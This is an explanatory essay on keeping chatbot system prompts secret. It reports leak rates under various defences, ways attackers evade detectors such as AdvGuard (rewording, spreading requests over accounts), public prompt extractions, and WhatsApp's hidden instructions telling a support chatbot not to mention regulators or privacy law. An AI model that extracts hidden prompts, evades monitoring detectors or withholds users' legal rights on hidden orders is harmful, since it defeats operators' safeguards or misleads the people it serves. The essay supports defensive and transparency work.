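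The wording of a confidentiality instruction also affects how often a model leaks the secret. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each plain confidentiality sentence as a short list of rules. The rules forbade partial disclosure, required the model to refuse any request that would reveal the secret, and stated that they took priority over the user's instructions. They didn't mention YAML or any other format. Leaks through YAML fell from 61% to 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 89% to 54% for Llama 3 8B. A developer who tightens a rule this way should also check that the model will still convert a user's own text into YAML.

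### Detectors, filters and substitute prompts

Other defences work outside the prompt's wording. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with their own detector, AdvGuard. The table shows results for two of the four open models they tested. The attacker was LeakAgent, a program trained to extract prompts, which could adjust its requests after each reply.

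| Defence | Whole prompt leaked, Llama 3.2 | Whole prompt leaked, Qwen 2.5 | Similarity of meaning, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Instructions before and after the user's message | 81% | 95% | 0.99 |
| Output filter | 12% | 33% | 0.63 |
| Obfuscated prompt | 3% | 14% | 0.30 |
| New answer from a dummy prompt (PromptKeeper) | 2% | 3% | 0.21 |
| Question detector (AdvGuard) | 1% | 9% | 0.25 |

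The models in this comparison are small and follow instructions less reliably than the leading commercial models, so the poor results for instructions may not apply to current products.

Question detectors screen queries for attacks before they reach the model. Two existing detectors, which judge each query alone, caught about 35% and 72% of LeakAgent's queries. AdvGuard caught 94% to 99.5%. It first checks each query alone and then links it to the most similar earlier query in the same session. An attacker who keeps rewording a request creates a large cluster of linked queries, and AdvGuard's small neural network classifies the cluster as an attack or as ordinary work, such as editing a text.

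AdvGuard analyses a cluster only after it contains 30 queries. Until then it relies on checking queries individually, which caught only 69% of attacks when the researchers tested that check alone on conversations. An attack can succeed before then, as Bing's chatbot revealed its rules in one reply. An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts.

AdvGuard wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of harmless queries in ordinary conversations. False alarms are a larger problem than these low rates make them seem, because a real service would probably see far fewer attacks than the researchers' mixed tests, where one query in ten was an attack. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, even the lower rate would mean about 13 harmless queries flagged for each attack caught. AdvGuard also blocks the rest of the session when it flags a cluster, which makes each mistake more annoying.

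An output filter checks the answer instead of the question. El Yadini argues that this is the only lasting fix for the assistant Quarkslab tested, because its guardrail judged the question, and an attacker can always find another question. The filter in the table did much worse than you would expect from that argument. It removes text that overlaps with the prompt, so a translation, paraphrase or encoded copy can get through.

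The two findings are compatible because they involved different kinds of leaked material. Tool calls and classifier results have a fixed structure that software can recognise, so an application can pass on only the final answer. Prose is harder to filter because a summary of a rule may share few words with the original.

Some defences use a substitute prompt to keep the original away from the user's questions, or at least out of the answers. PromptKeeper runs a statistical test on each answer to check whether it reveals the hidden prompt. If the test flags an answer, the model generates a new one using a dummy prompt instead. PromptKeeper leaked the least of all the defences on Qwen 2.5 and slightly more than AdvGuard on Llama 3.2, but every flagged answer has to be generated twice. The dummy prompt also needs to contain the product's safety rules, or an attacker could switch them off by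 provoking a suspected leak.

Another kind replaces the words with numbers trained to have the same effect on the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) calls this a soft system prompt. A user who extracted the numbers would get nothing readable. Developers who use a model through an API usually can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's internals. Reviewers can't read the numbers either, so they would have to approve the original text and then test whether the numbers produce the same behaviour. Someone could still work out many of the rules by studying the product's ordinary answers, since those have to follow the same rules as before.

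## Deciding whether to keep a system prompt secret

Detectors, filters and confidentiality instructions make a system prompt harder to extract, but a company cannot count on them to keep a popular product's prompt secret for long. It therefore has to decide what it can safely put in the prompt, whether the chatbot should try to conceal it, and whether to publish an official copy.

### Harmless, unconcealed and published prompts

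A system prompt should contain nothing that would do harm if a stranger read it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gives this advice in its 2025 entry on system prompt leakage. It tells developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep passwords and access keys out of it. In one of OWASP's examples, the prompt for a bank's chatbot states the daily transaction limit. An attacker who learns the limit gains little if the bank's own software rejects transfers above it. But if only the prompt enforces the limit, the attacker now knows which rule to talk the chatbot out of. OWASP's 2026 entry is broader and covers other hidden context as well as the system prompt.

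The same principle applies to safety rules. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published prompt for that model, includes a rule that forbids Claude to explain the slang people use to trade images of child abuse. The rule doesn't list any of the slang. A list would have helped the people the rule was meant to stop learn those terms.

Once a prompt is harmless, the company can delete the confidentiality instruction and let the chatbot answer questions about its rules. Anthropic seems to do this with the descriptions of Claude's tools, which tell the model how to search the web or create a file. Anthropic leaves them out of the prompts it publishes, but when Willison asked Claude in April 2026 for an exact copy of each description, Claude complied. A chatbot that can discuss its prompt doesn't have to dodge sincere questions, and it can quote the text that applies to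 the current conversation. However, it may misquote that text, and its answers don't give outsiders an official record of what changed and when.

Publication creates that record, but the company then vouches for the text and has to keep it current. A company may decide against this work even if its prompt is harmless. A shop's chatbot prompt, for example, may contain only opening hours and the returns policy, and few people would read it if the shop published it. A tutoring company whose main asset is a long, carefully tested prompt has a stronger reason for secrecy, because trade secret law generally protects only information that its owner has tried to keep secret.

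### Who secrecy keeps out

The usual first argument for publishing a system prompt is that determined people can get it anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps it from ordinary users. There is good evidence for this in large products. *System prompt exfiltration of Meta AI agent in WhatsApp* (rizi85) describes how a researcher got the assistant's prompt with simple techniques and was surprised by how easy it was. According to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted what he presented as the full prompt of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a little over two hours after its release in November 2026.

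One objection is that secrecy still deters casual misuse. Most people who would like to get round a rule won't spend an evening extracting it, and a confidentiality instruction can protect many of a prompt's specific details. But only one person has to succeed and post the text for everyone else to read it. If each person who tries has a chance p of extracting the prompt, and n people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

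1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt to extract a system prompt has a 1% chance of success. Ten attempts then give a 9.6% chance of a leak, and 500 attempts give 99.3%. Secrecy may therefore work quite well for a small insurance company's chatbot, which hardly anyone wants to attack, but it's close to useless for a product with millions of users, some of whom extract prompts as a hobby.

Companies also worry that rivals will copy their work. Secrecy doesn't do much to keep a prompt from a rival AI company, which will be very determined to get it, but it does make copying legally riskier, since a company that uses leaked text may have to explain where it came from. A prompt is also partly a set of corrections to one model's tendencies, and those corrections may be useless or harmful in another model. The worry is more justified for tool descriptions and step-by-step procedures, which can contain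 a good deal of product design. A company concerned about copying could publish its rules of behaviour and keep those parts private.

### What users gain from reading the rules

Hidden rules affect what people get from a product, and users can't always work them out from its answers. For example, in the Claude Opus 5 prompts dated October 30 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to give doses of children's over-the-counter medicines from memory. If Claude can't find the product's label, it should point the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. A parent who knows this rule will understand that turning on web search may get a better answer.

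The November version also has detailed rules on voting. Claude may name a candidate whose positions fit what a user cares about, but it should not fill out a ballot or name a party, even when the user asks which party suits them. Voters have an interest in knowing how a chatbot will steer such a conversation.

The first published Opus 5 prompt, dated July 24, is roughly 22,000 characters long. Few people will read instructions of that length, but programmers and journalists will, and they can explain them to others. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), the programmer Willison calls these prompts an "unofficial manual" for the product and points out that they often amount to a list of things a model used to do before it was told to stop.

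Attackers can also read a published system prompt, and a precise rule shows them which cases it doesn't cover. The rule about children's medicines applies only when the person explicitly says that the medicine is for a child, so a reader can see that not mentioning the child might get the model to give a dose. Few people have a motive to try this, because the likely victim is someone in their own family, but a similar gap in a rule about weapons would be serious.

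Keeping a system prompt secret hides gaps in its rules only from people who don't experiment. Users can learn much about what a rule covers whenever a chatbot accepts one request and declines a similar one. Writers can also close gaps in public, as Anthropic tried to do with a rule on song lyrics. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) quotes the rule, which covers users who paste in a song one line at a time and say they wrote it. The rule also tells Claude to judge a work's age from its own knowledge, whatever the user says. An attacker who reads it learns mainly that two obvious tricks probably won't work.

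Published safety instructions can still be useful. The safety instructions in Anthropic's app prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better, and Anthropic publishes a core version of that prompt. This doesn't show that publication gives attackers no help. Measuring that would require comparing two groups of attackers on the same product, one with the text and one without.

Some details are worth withholding even when the rest of the prompt is public, such as the number of messages that makes an account look like a spammer's, or the phrases that trigger a classifier. Spammers could use these details to learn exactly what to avoid, while honest users have little use for them.

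### Catching bad edits

Publication also lets outsiders notice changes that the company did not announce or did not think through. The dated history of prompts that xAI promised after Grok's "white genocide" posts later let reporters trace a change in Grok's politics to particular lines. Anthropic also publishes its prompts, and Willison's software checks those pages once a day and records each change. He has an OpenAI model summarise the changes, because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions without being influenced by them.

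When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, a comparison of their system prompts showed a new section on lyrics, which appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. It also showed that Anthropic had dropped several rules against encouraging emotional dependence. The old prompt had told Claude not to thank people for reaching out, invite them to keep talking or repeat that it was willing to talk. There may be a good reason for dropping these rules, such as better training, but nobody outside Anthropic could have asked about it without seeing both prompts.

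An incomplete published prompt can also mislead the people who check it. The Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The published Fable 5.1 prompt omitted this, so a careful reader would have concluded that Anthropic had removed the ability. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, its reply gave detailed rules for ending a conversation and attributed them to a separate block of instructions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but this one fits what Anthropic admits about unpublished versions.

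The same uncertainty affects the lyrics rule. The Opus 5 prompt of November 9 has no lyrics section, so a reader can't tell whether Opus 5 may quote lyrics more freely than Fable 5.1 or receives the rule in a block that Anthropic doesn't publish.

A company can reduce this problem by generating the public copy automatically from the live prompt and describing each omitted part in a sentence. But writers who know that reporters will read the prompt may put an embarrassing rule in an unpublished block, or train it into the model, where it is harder to see and undo.

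### What the main companies publish

Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reports that chatbot makers usually guarded their system prompts closely when Anthropic began publishing its own in 2024. Anthropic and xAI now publish prompts for their main chatbots. OpenAI, Google and Meta publish related material instead.

| Company | Official text | What it leaves out |
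|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated core prompts for the Claude apps | Prompts for chats with web search, tool descriptions, the wording of reminders, and the prompts of Claude Code and Cowork |
| xAI | Grok's prompts on GitHub, with their history | In July 2025, the old instructions that other code had revived |
| OpenAI | The Model Spec, and the prompt of its open-source coding tool, Codex CLI | ChatGPT's full prompt |
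| Google | The prompt of its open-source coding tool, Gemini CLI | The Gemini app's prompt |
| Meta | A suggested prompt for developers who use Llama 4 | The prompt of its own assistant, Meta AI |

OpenAI's Model Spec is in some ways more useful than a system prompt, because it explains the reasons for its rules and covers behaviour that OpenAI tries to produce through training, which no prompt would reveal. But it describes OpenAI's aims, whereas a prompt is the text a model actually receives. If an employee added a line to ChatGPT's prompt that contradicted the Spec, reading the Spec would not reveal the change.

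Google and OpenAI made the prompts of their coding tools public by making the software public. Anthropic chose not to publish Claude Code's prompt, but people have recovered parts of it by decompiling the software, so the main effect of that choice is that the public has no authoritative copy.

### Claude's published and leaked prompts

A leaked version of the Claude Opus 5 prompt from July 2026 is about 200,000 characters long, roughly nine times the length of the text Anthropic published that month. The published version covers refusals, child safety, users' wellbeing, political balance and the limits of the model's knowledge. It mentions web search, file creation and memory as features that users can turn on, but omits the instructions for using them.

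Anthropic now warns readers that it publishes only one version of the core prompt. An earlier copy of the page didn't include this warning, so its readers could easily have mistaken the published text for the whole prompt.

The gap looks even larger for Fable 5.2. 凤凰网 gives the leaked text as 953,659 characters and the published one as 31,881, about 3.3% as long. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic because Pliny took the text from Claude Code, while the published prompt is for the chat apps. About 330,000 characters of the leak are definitions of 128 tools, which are mostly technical. But the core rules on behaviour, memory and safety alone come to about 196,000 characters, six times the length of the published prompt.

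Some of the leaked rules would interest ordinary users. Under one, Claude should refuse to trade shares, transfer money or type in a real password, even with the user's permission. Under another, it blocks the file-deletion command by default on a connected computer. Both rules protect people from damaging mistakes, and it's hard to see what Anthropic would lose by publishing them. A rule that Claude shouldn't launch extra copies of the model unless asked has a more commercial purpose, since each copy has to process the context again at considerable cost.

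The most surprising passage is about kernels, programs that make AI chips run efficiently. According to the leaked text, Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's ability to optimise them during training, and the prompt instructs Claude to doubt its own judgement on such tasks and consult outside documents. The published Opus 5 prompts offer slight support for this. The October version lists biology, cybersecurity and AI research as areas where Fable 5.1 has extra safety measures that its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, lacks. The November version drops AI research from the list for Fable 5.2, which would make sense if Anthropic had moved that restriction into the training that both new models share.

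If the passage is genuine, the instruction itself helps users by making a weakened model more careful. But an engineer paying for help with kernels would want to know about the weakness before starting.

### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

In October 2026, instructions meant for a WhatsApp chatbot became public without anyone extracting them from the chatbot. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes how Saltman's company, Redact, found them on October 8 in the code of WhatsApp's help pages, where browsers received the text but did not display it. Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Redact sells software that deletes people's data from online services, so it had a commercial interest in the story, but copies in the Internet Archive confirm the wording.

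One block of hidden text was on the page about deleting an account. Users can delete a WhatsApp account only from the app on their main phone, with a working number. Someone who has lost the phone or the number has to wait. WhatsApp deletes a deactivated account after 30 days, and generally deletes an inactive one after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The hidden text repeated these periods and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also told the chatbot not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually, or that the user could try another phone with an active number.

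Another block, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. It told the chatbot not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability, or refer to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, "including when a user raises them directly". It ended by referring people to a qualified legal professional.

WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe tells users that they may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another regulator. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) notes that the GDPR itself grants both this right and the right to have personal data erased.

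The blocks were still there on the evening of October 15, and Redact found all 102 gone early on October 18. WhatsApp told WIRED that the blocks were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. A spokesperson said WhatsApp wanted its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". WhatsApp didn't say in its reply whether the chatbot still has the same instructions.

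Nobody has shown that the chatbot obeyed the instructions. Redact read them but did not test the chatbot's answers, and models often fail to follow instructions placed inside a document. A tester could have asked the chatbot the same question about a lost phone several dozen times before and after October 18, and counted how often it mentioned a regulator.

The case also exposes a weakness in promises to publish "the system prompt". Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* that the hidden text sat near a page element whose name included "LLMInclude". The chatbot probably received these instructions together with the help articles it looked up. If so, WhatsApp could have published the chatbot's entire system prompt without revealing any of the hidden instructions. A useful promise would cover every standing instruction the company writes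 for the model, wherever it stores the text.

### Which hidden rules protect users

Most of the 102 blocks were routine, such as notes on commonly confused words. The others differ in whom they help, and the table includes a judgement on five of them.

| Hidden rule | Benefit to users | Benefit to WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Never suggest entering a false age | Helps keep children out of features meant for older people | Helps it comply with age limits |
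| Don't suggest that WhatsApp can delete an account manually | Prevents a false promise, if staff really can't do it | Fewer requests to handle |
| Give no legal opinions | Prevents unreliable advice on a serious matter | Keeps the chatbot from making damaging statements |
| Don't mention privacy laws, even if the user does | Very little | Makes a legal claim less likely |
| Don't recommend a regulator | None | Makes a complaint less likely |

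WhatsApp's explanation fits the rule on legal opinions. A chatbot that misjudges a user's case could cost that person money, and many companies would give it the same instruction. The explanation doesn't fit the rule on regulators, because telling someone where they can complain requires no legal judgement. WhatsApp's privacy policy does this in one sentence, which the chatbot could have repeated, adding that it couldn't assess the complaint.

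A rule that protects the company can still be proper. Anthropic's rule on song lyrics protects Anthropic from lawsuits and can annoy a user who wants the words to a chorus, but Anthropic published it, so people can criticise it or use another product. WhatsApp's rule on regulators worked against the user's interests and contradicted what the company said in public, and the people it affected had no way to know about it.

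Before adding a hidden rule, its author can imagine showing it beside the chatbot's answer. Users would probably be reassured to read "We don't let this assistant guess at medicine doses", but few companies would show "We have told this assistant not to mention the regulator". This test doesn't work for rules that are only effective if attackers don't know them, such as a spam-detection threshold. For those, the author can ask whether an honest user would approve of the rule after hearing the reason for it.

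### What the law requires

The most direct official reference to system prompts is in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a US executive order of July 2025 on the language models that federal agencies buy. It cites Gemini's historical images as an example of the problem. The order says that developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It tells the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing rules for agencies, to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

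The budget office issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Under the guidance, agencies ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They may also request further details, including system prompts, if they need them. A vendor can satisfy such a request by showing the prompt to the agency, so the guidance doesn't give the public a right to read it.

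European rules on general-purpose AI also favour disclosure to officials. For example, signatories of the EU's code of practice give reports to the AI Office. The EU's AI Act separately requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but this duty doesn't cover the chatbot's instructions. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but doesn't specifically require them to publish system prompts.

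General laws can still apply to what a hidden instruction does. The GDPR requires companies to tell people about their right to complain when collecting their data, and WhatsApp's privacy policy does so. It is less clear whether a company undermines that duty by telling its support chatbot to avoid the subject. A regulator would want to know what the chatbot told people, which is a reason to keep old prompts and a sample of conversations, even if the company never publishes them.
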